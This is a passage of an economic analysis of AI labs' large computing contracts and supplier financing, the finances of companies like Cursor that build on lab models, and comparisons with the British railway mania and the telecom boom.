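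| OpenAI's supplier | Amount | Length | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | five years | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not given | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | not given | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | not given | Partly cancellable |
| TensorWave | 457 megawatts, price not given | six years | Not disclosed |

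The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion in October. OpenAI plans to spend even more than it has contracted for. It told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, but by July the figure had risen to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest comes from a September report in The Information, which Parekh discussed before the prospectus came out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the highest, which comes from the November 10 amendment.

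| Total | Document | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | Press report, September | Computing deals known at the time | Parekh |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | First filing, October 26 | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus the later Google chips | Forlini |
| $630 billion | First filing | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment | Tully |
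| Up to $750 billion | First filing | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $795 billion | First filing | Computing payments over ten years | Bernstein and Cummings |
| About $800 billion | First filing | A sum of the amounts for each named partner | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, November 2 | All purchase and lease commitments, without the later Google chips | Sean |
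| $900.9 billion | Amendment, November 10 | The same categories, updated | EconoTimes |

The first filing left its total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves, and they disagreed about what to count. Including the later Google chips would bring the November 2 total to more than $1 trillion. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that total either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or comes from cancellable contracts.

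Estimates of how much Anthropic cannot cancel also differ. Tully gives $441 billion and AIStockWire $441.7 billion, while Bernstein and Cummings give $516 billion. The three big cloud contracts account for $276.2 billion of AIStockWire's figure. The remaining $165.5 billion is close to the value of the Broadcom leases, which suggests that Anthropic can't cancel those either.

### Whether the labs can afford it

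The burden depends heavily on revenue, because the payments stay the same when sales fall. The table takes the even $80 billion a year and subtracts it, along with all other costs, from Anthropic's revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Result if other costs are 30% of revenue | Result if other costs are 45% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | −$10 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | +$25 billion | +$2.5 billion |
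| $200 billion | +$60 billion | +$30 billion |

Anthropic's other costs were 45 percent of revenue in the third quarter, or 33 percent without the charge for donations, so the middle column is slightly optimistic.

The actual payments vary from year to year. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic owes about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, and much less afterward. If revenue in 2028 is $195 billion, the middle of the company's own projection, and other costs are 30 percent of revenue, Anthropic has about $19 billion left. If revenue is a quarter lower, it loses about $15 billion. Its customers have committed to buying only a small fraction of what Anthropic owes, and most of them can leave at short notice.

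On the SemiAnalysis panel reported by 许, the firm's data center specialist, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, called Anthropic's computing commitments manageable. Ontiveros said Anthropic could leave some contracts on 90 days' notice and would have about $200 billion in cash after its listing. The commitments, then thought to total $500 billion, were about six times Anthropic's run rate, whereas OpenAI's had once been 70 times its own. Ontiveros also compared them with Anthropic's Nscale deal, which costs about $100 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $500 billion would buy five gigawatts, but Anthropic had secured considerably more.

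The argument about cash is strong for the next few years. With the money it raised in November, Anthropic had about $250 billion, enough to cover two and a half years of scheduled payments without any revenue if it spent the cash only on computing. The comparison with revenue is weaker now, because $900.9 billion is 11 times the late-November run rate. Ontiveros also expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, well above Anthropic's own projection.

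The right to cancel helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because SpaceX has it too. SpaceX expects to charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the capacity, and SpaceX can give notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its conditional capacity after September 2027, so Anthropic could lose the SpaceX computers before replacements arrive. Being able to leave easily makes a contract less of a burden for a lab, but if the supplier can also leave easily, the contract is a weak barrier against rivals.

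According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for them if demand is weak. Because of this caution, Anthropic had to buy expensive computing at short notice when demand turned out higher, which reduced its third-quarter profit.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic, with a smaller revenue run rate and large operating losses. Even an improved July forecast had it burning $278 billion of cash, according to Stan. OpenAI has to keep raising money to meet its commitments, while Anthropic could meet its own from sales if its growth continues.

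The contracts could also lower prices for everyone. A lab that has to pay for computers even when they sit idle saves little by not using them. Suppose that serving a request costs $1, of which 90 cents goes to computing the lab has already promised to buy. Any price above 10 cents is then better than no sale. If several labs have too much capacity, they could push prices far below their full cost. That would keep newcomers away, but the existing labs would lose money.

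### How circular financing works

A supplier can help a lab pay for these contracts by investing in it:

1. A chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares.
2. The lab spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's products, which cost $3 billion to make.
3. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit.
4. The lab reports a new valuation, and the chipmaker owns shares recorded at $10 billion.

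The $10 billion is back with the chipmaker. The chipmaker has given the lab products that cost it $3 billion and received shares in return, and no outside customer has paid anything yet.

Anthropic's deals resemble this, but the investments are much smaller than the purchases. Zinner gives the terms of Google's and Amazon's financing, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes Broadcom's:

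| Supplier | Shares bought under 2026 agreements, before the listing | Further financing | Anthropic's purchases or rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | up to $20 billion, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | up to $15 billion, in steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity | at least $110.0 billion |
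| Broadcom | none | up to $42 billion of notes that can only pay Broadcom's own rent | about $161 billion |

An investor's money can also return to it through a third company. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. That computing runs on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment can come back to it through Microsoft. The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also customers of Anthropic and buy its models.

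Such financing is ordinary supplier credit when the buyer has paying customers, would have bought the product anyway and pays a fair interest rate. Broadcom's notes, a clear example, carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

The financing inflates demand when the lab could not or would not have bought the product without it. Telecom equipment makers lent to such customers in the late 1990s. The financing can also inflate prices. A supplier might charge $10 billion for chips worth $8 billion and return the extra $2 billion by overpaying for the lab's shares. That would overstate both the supplier's revenue and the lab's valuation. Anthropic's suppliers paid the same price as other investors in November, which makes an overpayment unlikely in that sale,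 but the private deals are harder to judge.

For Anthropic, most of the demand appears real, since its customers pay far more than its computing costs. Suppliers' financing totals at most $118 billion, or 13 percent of the commitments, counting the financing in the table together with the $26.0 billion of shares they bought in November. Suppliers' money matters more over the next year, since the $41 billion they had already paid for shares in 2026 equals 58 percent of the computing and infrastructure payments due by September 2027. OpenAI's purchases depend more on outside capital because it spends far more than it earns.

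Outsiders can follow only part of these flows. In *Adding it Up: Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. It found eighteen relationships, but both sides named only four of them.

### Who loses if a lab fails

If an AI lab fails, its shareholders lose first, and they now include its suppliers. The suppliers would also lose future payments, but they could rent the computers to somebody else. A cloud firm that expected $10 billion a year from the lab and rented the same computers to another customer for $6 billion would lose $4 billion a year.

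Some of the loss would fall on lenders and guarantors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's own computing projects, much of it arranged in early 2026 before revenue rose sharply. A separate company used about $35 billion of it to buy Google chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the lenders depend on the chips' value for the other $6 billion. According to Ontiveros, such guarantees exist because nobody could finance a data center on Anthropic's credit alone.

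Large cloud providers can absorb a lost customer more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little near-term risk for the large providers but more for companies that rent out computing and rely on expensive loans. Nscale is an extreme case, with commitments worth 3,133 times its annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline* (2026). SpaceX is also exposed, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

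Investors in the AI labs' suppliers already react to news about the labs. On October 8, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent, Oracle's 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent when the Financial Times reported a lower run rate for OpenAI than the figure investors had been using. The earlier figure was higher because investors had adjusted it to be comparable with Anthropic's run rate, which includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's does not.

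A real failure would cost the cloud firm more than the $10 billion example suggests. A big lab is most likely to fail when customers are buying less AI or paying much less for it. Other labs would then have spare computers too, so the cloud firm might find nobody willing to pay even the $6 billion.

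## Companies built on other firms' models

Application companies rarely sign computing contracts on this scale, but they depend on the labs much as the labs depend on cloud firms. They are also far smaller than the labs. An analysis by The Information, summarized in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, put the annual revenue of 34 AI startups at close to $80 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 percent of it, and the other 32 shared roughly $9 billion. Many of those 32 paid the labs for models out of their revenue, so the $80 billion counts some money twice.

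### A supplier that can also compete

The lab that supplies an application company's model sets the price of the company's largest expense. Even if a contract forbids the lab to train on the content of the company's requests, it can see how many requests the company sends and how fast that number grows, so it learns which products people will pay for. If a product sells well, the lab can launch its own version without paying list price for the model.

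Imagine a coding assistant that costs $40 a month. Each task costs 60 cents at the lab's list price and 15 cents for the lab to serve, as in the earlier subscription example. Hosting, payment fees and support add $4 per customer. A typical customer runs 40 tasks a month and a heavy one runs 200:

| Per customer, per month | Application company, typical user | Application company, heavy user | Lab selling the same plan, typical user | Lab selling the same plan, heavy user |
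|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Models | $24 | $120 | $6 | $30 |
| Other direct costs | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Left over | +$12 | −$84 | +$30 | +$6 |
| Gross margin | 30% | −210% | 75% | 15% |

The application company loses as much on one heavy user as it earns on seven typical ones, while the lab makes money on both kinds of user. If the lab raised its list price by half, the application company would make no profit even on a typical user.

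A margin squeeze, in competition law, occurs when the gap between a supplier's wholesale and retail prices is too small for an efficient rival to survive on. The wholesale price can even exceed the retail price. By SemiAnalysis's figures, an application company that bought all the tokens in a $200 Claude plan at list price would pay forty times what Anthropic charges its own subscriber. The difference is usually smaller, because large customers negotiate discounts and few subscribers use their whole allowance.

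Even a company with a rich parent can find heavy users too expensive. In April 2026, Microsoft's GitHub paused new sign-ups for paid plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, because a handful of requests often cost more to serve than the monthly fee, according to Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch*.

### How Cursor grew

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program developers use to write code with the help of AI models. Anysphere's annualized sales grew from $100 million to $1 billion in 2025 (Au Yeung, 2025, Wall Street Journal). The valuations below and most of the revenue figures come from the company directory Komo (*How much has Anysphere raised?*), and the April 2026 revenue figure from The Decoder.

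| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 25 |
| June 2025 | $0.5 billion | $9.9 billion | 20 |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 | $3 billion | about $50 billion (in talks) | 17 |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | $60 billion (sale price) | 15 |

Cursor was selling below cost for much of this time. The venture capital newsletter Newcomer reported in 2025 that the company's gross margin was negative overall and changed from week to week.

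In June 2025 Cursor tried to pass more of its model bill on to users. Its $20 plan had included 500 requests a month to the best models. Under the new terms, $20 bought $20 of usage at the AI labs' own prices, or about 225 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to the jobs site Simplify. At that rate, a subscriber who used all 500 requests under the old plan had been getting about $44 of usage for $20.

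Some users ran out of their allowance after a few prompts and faced charges they hadn't expected. Cursor's chief executive apologized for explaining the pricing change badly and offered refunds for surprise charges between June 16 and July 4. Run-rate revenue still doubled between June and November despite the higher price, but that total combines old and new customers, so it doesn't show how many of the angry users left.

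The change did not make Cursor profitable either. Its gross margin was minus 23 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The true margin may have been even lower, because The Information reports that Cursor books some of its inference costs as marketing.

Contrary Research puts Cursor's loss for its last fiscal year at nearly $900 million. If revenue ran at about $1.5 billion a year during the January quarter, direct costs exceeded revenue by about $86 million that quarter. Four such quarters would add up to $345 million, so most of the loss probably came from salaries, model training and other costs not counted in gross margin.

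### Competing with its own suppliers

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. By November its revenue run rate was about $1 billion, the same as Cursor's. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code, while Cursor's was $2 billion. OpenAI's Codex was also growing quickly. Cursor was paying both labs for models, so its sales helped fund its strongest competitors.

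Cursor responded by building a cheaper model, Composer, which it introduced in late 2025. It also began sending some work to Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi, and later confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. According to TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation*, these cheaper models lifted Cursor's gross margin slightly above zero by April 2026.

With the $40 subscription, if half of a typical user's tasks go to a model that costs 12 cents a task instead of 60, the model bill falls from $24 to $14.40 and the margin rises from 30 to 54 percent. The company still loses $36 a month on a heavy user, down from $84.

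Cursor, too, made a gross profit on large companies in April 2026 but still lost money on individual developers, according to estimates by Sacra. Its pricing was part of the reason. The $200 plan offered twenty times as much usage as the $20 plan for ten times the price, so the heaviest users paid half as much per unit.

### The sale to SpaceX

In early 2026 Cursor tried to raise billions of dollars at a valuation of about $50 billion. Contrary Research reports that several late-stage investors declined, often because they had just invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and did not want to back a competitor. Cursor eventually lined up $2 billion from Nvidia and two venture firms, then cancelled the round when SpaceX made a better offer. SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion and agreed to pay $10 billion for their joint work if it chose not to.

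In June, SpaceX used its right to buy Cursor and paid in its own shares. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted a product that could compete with Claude Code and Codex. The purchase closed on August 14. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor does not prove that Cursor had a durable advantage. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a skeptical note on the April deal, calculated that the price was 30 times run-rate revenue. But SpaceX was paying for more than future subscription profits. It also got engineers, whom its AI business had been losing, and Cursor's records of how developers edit and accept code, which are useful for training a coding model.

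It also mattered that SpaceX paid in shares. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* notes that the price equaled about 5 percent of SpaceX's value when the deal was announced but about 2 percent when SpaceX went ahead, because SpaceX's valuation had doubled to $2.5 trillion. A buyer whose shares have risen that much can afford to pay generously. Investors who had bought into Cursor at a $29.3 billion valuation in November 2025 roughly doubled their money in seven months, although the company had never shown that it could make a profit.

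Cursor also lost a supplier because of the sale. In late August OpenAI used a contract clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* set November 12 as the proposed shutoff date and ruled out supplying any new models before then, including Astra. OpenAI gave past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies as its reason. The decision also helps Codex, though OpenAI didn't mention that in its statement.

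Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected it to bring in more than $1 billion a year, according to Simplify's summary of a report in Wired. That sum is about a quarter of Cursor's revenue in June but about 2 percent of OpenAI's October run rate. A split was therefore a much greater risk for Cursor than for OpenAI. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching protect a customer who leaves a provider but not one whose provider leaves, so the law offered Cursor little help.

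By then Cursor had a substitute in Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI business and added to every plan. Anthropic was also still supplying Claude. But Cursor had attracted many developers by letting them choose among the leading labs' models, and it could no longer offer all of them.

Cursor's finances at the end of 2026 are hard to see because SpaceX reports Cursor's revenue together with revenue from Grok, the social network X and the computing that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google. The AI division that combines them had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At a run rate of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have added about $0.5 billion in the seven weeks after the purchase, or 7 percent of the division's revenue. Cursor's margin now depends on what SpaceX charges its own subsidiary for computing,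 so even a published margin would be weak evidence that the product pays for itself.

### Windsurf, Harvey and Humane

In spring 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a smaller competitor of Cursor, for about $3 billion. In June, before the sale was complete, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to buy what Claude capacity it could from other providers and steer its users toward Google's models.

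The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Three days later the startup Cognition agreed to buy the rest, including the product, the brand and most of the staff, reportedly for about $250 million. Windsurf had annual revenue of about $82 million, so its customers and product sold for only about three times revenue, while investors valued Cursor at 20 times. Because most of the money was spent on a license and a small group of people, buyers apparently saw little durable value in the customers.

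Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude once Cognition owned Windsurf. It kept supplying Claude to Cursor even after a direct competitor bought Cursor. IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic did so because it needs SpaceX's computing power. If that is right, an application company's access to models can depend on deals it has no part in.

Harvey, the legal assistant, has so far avoided this kind of trouble. It started with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's startup fund was an early investor. In May 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google. By then, seven general models had beaten Harvey's original system on the company's own legal benchmark. Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion in December 2025, so they evidently thought it had a more durable advantage than a specialized model.

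A few weeks later Anthropic tested that belief by releasing free add-ons for its Claude Cowork assistant, including one that reviews contracts. Shares in software, financial services and asset management lost about $285 billion of value, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell by as much as 18 percent, according to *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026). The fall is better evidence of what investors feared than of whether law firms would replace a product they had already approved.

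Humane failed because few people wanted its $699 wearable assistant, which relied largely on OpenAI's models. In February 2025 HP bought most of its assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in, and the devices stopped working within weeks.

### How much application companies earn and how many customers they lose

Nearly all the broader data come from firms with a commercial interest in AI. *State of AI 2025*, by the startup investor Bessemer Venture Partners, describes two groups of fast-growing AI companies. The fastest growers had an average gross margin of about 25 percent, and the steadier group had about 60 percent. Established software companies usually have margins of 70 to 80 percent. Bessemer sampled only about 20 companies and chose them for their success, so startups in general may well do worse.

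The difference between the two groups fits the subsidy explanation, since a company that charges less than its rivals for the same models will grow faster and keep less of each sale. But subsidies may not be the cause, since customers may prefer products that do more of their work, and those products use more computing.

ChartMogul, which sells software for tracking subscriptions, published figures on customer losses in 2025. Among the AI companies that use its software, net revenue retention was only 48 percent, or 40 percent excluding customers' upgrades. It was about 85 percent for companies that charged more than $250 a month.

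ChartMogul's clients are mostly small, so its figures are weak evidence about Harvey or about Cursor's business with large companies. But they help explain why growth can hide a weak product. A startup that keeps $48 of every $100 in revenue must replace more than half its revenue each year before it can grow. If it also sells below cost, investors are paying to acquire customers who will soon leave.

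### What could protect an application company

A lab that enters an application company's market has an equally good model and lower costs. To keep its customers, the application company needs to offer something the lab can't easily provide.

Records and routines stored in the product are one possible source of durable advantage. A law firm that keeps its templates, past reviews and approval steps in Harvey would have to rebuild them and retrain its lawyers if it switched to another product. Cursor has much less of this protection. Its users' code is stored in their own files, and the program is a modified version of a free Microsoft editor, so a developer can quickly open the same project in a rival's tool.

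Data can also give a startup an advantage if rivals can't buy it. Cursor recorded which suggestions developers accepted and used that data to train Composer. That lowered its costs, but Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar data from their own coding tools. Harvey licenses the American case law it relies on from LexisNexis, which sells its own AI assistant to lawyers. Harvey therefore depends on competitors for both its data and its models.

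Monasterio, who runs the insurance AI company Kalepa, argues that trust protects companies in fields where mistakes are expensive, because buyers there want security, consistent results and tests that match how the industry works. Monasterio has an obvious interest in this view, but it is plausible. An insurer that has spent a year getting a product past its lawyers and regulators won't replace it to save a little money. But regulation protects any company that has already won approval, and a lab with patience and money can win it too.

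Sales reach looked like one of Cursor's strengths. According to Sacra, more than 50,000 engineering teams used it, and its customers included nearly 70 percent of the thousand largest American companies. Cursor's gross profit came from its large customers. But many of these companies already buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they can easily add Claude Code or Codex to an existing contract.

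The freedom to switch suppliers is more valuable. An application company can send each task to whichever model does it best for the money and promise customers that they won't be stuck with one lab. Anthropic has little reason to offer that, because it would have to sell its competitors' models. But Windsurf could not satisfy developers who insisted on Claude by offering them another model, and an application company that sells itself to a lab usually gives up its neutrality.

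Open-weight models make this freedom more secure, since nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. They also limit what a lab can charge for work that open-weight models do well. They don't keep out other application companies, which can download the same files.

### Who benefits when models get cheaper

Many startups that sell below cost expect falling model prices to make them profitable. If the price of models halves, the $40 subscription could change in several ways:

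| Typical user | Price | Models | Other direct costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $40 | $24 | $4 | $12 |
| The company keeps its price | $40 | $12 | $4 | $24 |
| Rivals force it to pass on the saving | $28 | $12 | $4 | $12 |
| Customers run twice as many tasks | $40 | $24 | $4 | $12 |

When a lab cuts its prices, a company built on its models gains only if it can keep its own price and its customers don't use more. Rivals who buy from the same lab get the saving on the same day, so in a crowded market most of it will go to customers. A company can keep more of a saving that its rivals don't get. If Composer lets Cursor do a task for 12 cents while its competitors pay 60, Cursor can match their prices and keep the 48-cent difference until they find an equally cheap model.

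More use can also cancel the saving from lower model prices. An agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a tool that completes a line of code, and customers who pay a flat fee have no reason to use less. They also tend to ask for the newest and most expensive model. Charging by the task solves this problem for the seller, but customers then see every price cut and expect a share of it.

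Monasterio adds that cheaper models make it easier for a lab to offer the same product, and thinks a frontier model could rebuild many startups' software from a single prompt within six months. That probably overstates the threat to products like Harvey, where the software is only part of what the customer buys. Simple products may be at greater risk than Monasterio suggests, because customers could write the prompt themselves without waiting for the lab.

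Some investors conclude, more hopefully, that if models become interchangeable, labs will lose their pricing power and more of the profit could go to whichever company deals with the customer. This would happen only if the application were harder to replace than the model it runs on. Cursor would have been a good test, since token prices fell sharply between March and September 2026, but its last reported gross margin, slightly above zero, dates from April, before most of that fall.

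## What earlier investment bubbles show

Falling model prices help people who use AI, whether or not the companies that trained the models earn their money back. Railways and the internet similarly changed daily life while ruining many of the people who paid to build them.

In everyday speech, a bubble is a large rise in prices that later profits fail to justify, followed by a collapse. The economist Eugene Fama defines it more strictly as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018). His definition also requires that someone could have predicted the decline, which he doubts anyone can do.

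A useful project can still lose its investors most of their money. Suppose investors spend $100 million on a railway, expecting it to earn $10 million a year after running costs, but it earns only $2 million. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the railway is worth $20 million, so the first shareholders lose 80 percent. A buyer who pays $20 million for it then earns the normal 10 percent a year. If passengers would have paid $10 million a year more than their fares, the railway brings society $12 million a year. That exceeds the $10 million annual cost of capital, so the railway was worth building. If they would have paid only $5 million more, the total is $7 million, and the money would have done more good elsewhere.

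Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the AI boom a kind of "industrial bubble" but insisted that the investment would be worth it (Fortune, 2025). Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, is less sure that the public always gains from bubbles. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, told Harford that it was debatable whether the social gains from Britain's 1860s railway bubble outweighed the investors' losses.

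### British railways in the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction took years, so spending didn't peak until 1847, when it reached £44 million. That was 7.3 percent of Britain's GDP and more than twice its military spending. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

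Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry show what happened to demand:

| Year | Miles in service | Capital invested so far | Yearly revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4 million | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £307.6 million | £22.0 million | £2,527 |
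| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Railway traffic grew every year, but the network grew faster, and revenue per mile fell by 27 percent in three years. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. By then the country had a national railway system, and many of the investors who had paid for it had sold their shares at a loss.

The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, first sold at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Darwin's main holding fell by about 55 percent.

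Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) argues that the new railway lines earned too little for what they cost. Promoters had told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, and many investors hoped for £3,000. The lines cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000 to £1,500, so their annual revenue was 2.5 to 5 percent of their cost, before paying for coal and staff. Government bonds yielded about 3 percent at the time. Many histories blame fraud, in particular George Hudson, the "Railway King", who falsified accounts and stole from shareholders, but Odlyzko argues that fraud only hid the low revenue for a while.

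The East Anglian Railway was an extreme case. Its promoters planned to spend £764,400 on 87 miles of track and make a profit of £58,506 a year, a return of 7.7 percent. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 and had only 68 miles. In 1855 the line's revenue was £46,694, half of what they had forecast. If profit was the same share of revenue as in the plan, the return was about 2.4 percent.

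Some railway companies made their results look better by choosing which capital to count. A railway with 100 miles of old track might be building 200 more. Once 250 miles were open, it counted the profit from all 250 but paid dividends only on the shares that had funded 150, because shares in a new branch earned nothing until the whole branch opened. This made a true return of 3 percent look like 5 percent. Shareholders sometimes voted for this openly.

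In 1848 Arthur Smith, the railways' most vocal critic, published a pamphlet claiming that they made no profit and paid dividends out of new investors' money. He was wrong, because by the early 1850s new investment had nearly stopped and the major lines were still paying dividends, though smaller ones. Ed Zitron's claim that OpenAI's inference cost more than its revenue was wrong in a similar way. Both businesses earned something on their customers, but that did not establish whether they earned enough to justify their share prices.

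Investors in the 1840s also had a good reason to ignore warnings. Britain had been through a railway mania in the 1830s, about half as large, which had critics and a crash too. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents it as a counterexample to the usual moral about bubbles, because the railways it funded proved profitable for investors. People who had sold in the panic of 1837 regretted it. Ten years later, that experience encouraged others to hold on to shares that never recovered.

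### The internet and telecom boom

The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology stocks, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,049 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78 percent, to 1,114, and it did not regain its peak until 2015. Some of its companies barely had a business. The online shop Pets.com, for example, went public in February 2000 while selling goods for less than it paid for them, and closed that November.

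Telecom companies bet far more on the internet, laying new long-distance fiber-optic cable across the United States at a cost that Odlyzko puts at about $100 billion. Their forecasts relied on a claim from UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than tenfold a year. Traffic did grow that fast for a short time around 1995, but after that it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 10,000, while annual doubling multiplies it by 16. Investors could have noticed the error, because Global Crossing, which built a competing network, talked of traffic only doubling each year.

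Better equipment made the fiber surplus worse. Engineers learned to send dozens of signals down a single strand by giving each one its own color of light. If new equipment lets a strand carry 80 times as much and traffic grows 16-fold, the old cables can carry all of it without new ones. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using less than 3 percent of the fiber they had installed.

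Suppliers' loans kept telecom companies building their networks. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent young telecom companies money to buy its products. By 2000 it had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, close to a quarter of its yearly sales. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost both a customer and most of what Winstar owed it. Anthropic's suppliers own shares in it, so they also risk losing both a customer and the money they put into it.

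Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, and investigators found about $11 billion of false entries in WorldCom's accounts. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed. At the end of 2003, a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of what remained for $250 million, which valued the whole network at about $407 million. An owner who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make money, and cheap capacity helped online video and other services spread.

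Even companies that survived the dot-com crash could be poor investments. Amazon's shares fell 94 percent between late 1999 and 2001 and did not regain their old high until October 2009. Its revenue grew 15-fold over those ten years, from $1.6 billion to $24.5 billion, so a buyer at the peak who expected the company to grow was right but still earned nothing for a decade. Cisco, which sold internet routers, lost about $1 billion in fiscal 2001 and soon returned to large profits, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 price until December 2025.

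### Why prices rise so far

Economists and historians disagree about whether such episodes require anyone to be foolish. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in papers from 2006 and 2009 that rational investors could produce the same pattern. A standard formula gives the value of a company whose payout grows at a steady rate:

*value = next year's payout ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate)*

With a payout of $10, a 10 percent cost of capital and growth known to be 4 percent, the company is worth $167. If growth is equally likely to be 0 or 8 percent, the company is worth either $100 or $500, for an average of $300, so uncertainty alone nearly doubles the price. As the technology spreads, its failure would hurt the whole economy and not only a few small firms, so investors demand a higher return for the risk. If that raises the cost of capital to 12 percent, the average value falls 44 percent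 to $167, even though growth forecasts haven't changed.

Under this theory, a crash can happen because the technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi found support for it in American railroads before 1861 and in internet stocks. The evidence from Britain is weaker. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of share prices for 1843 to 1850 and found little sign that rising risk from the spread of railways explained the pattern. But Gareth Campbell, in a separate paper comparing railway shares with others, concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall of railway shares. Odlyzko disagrees, because reliable figures available at the time showed that demand could not support so many lines. The dispute is largely about Fama's question of what investors could have known.

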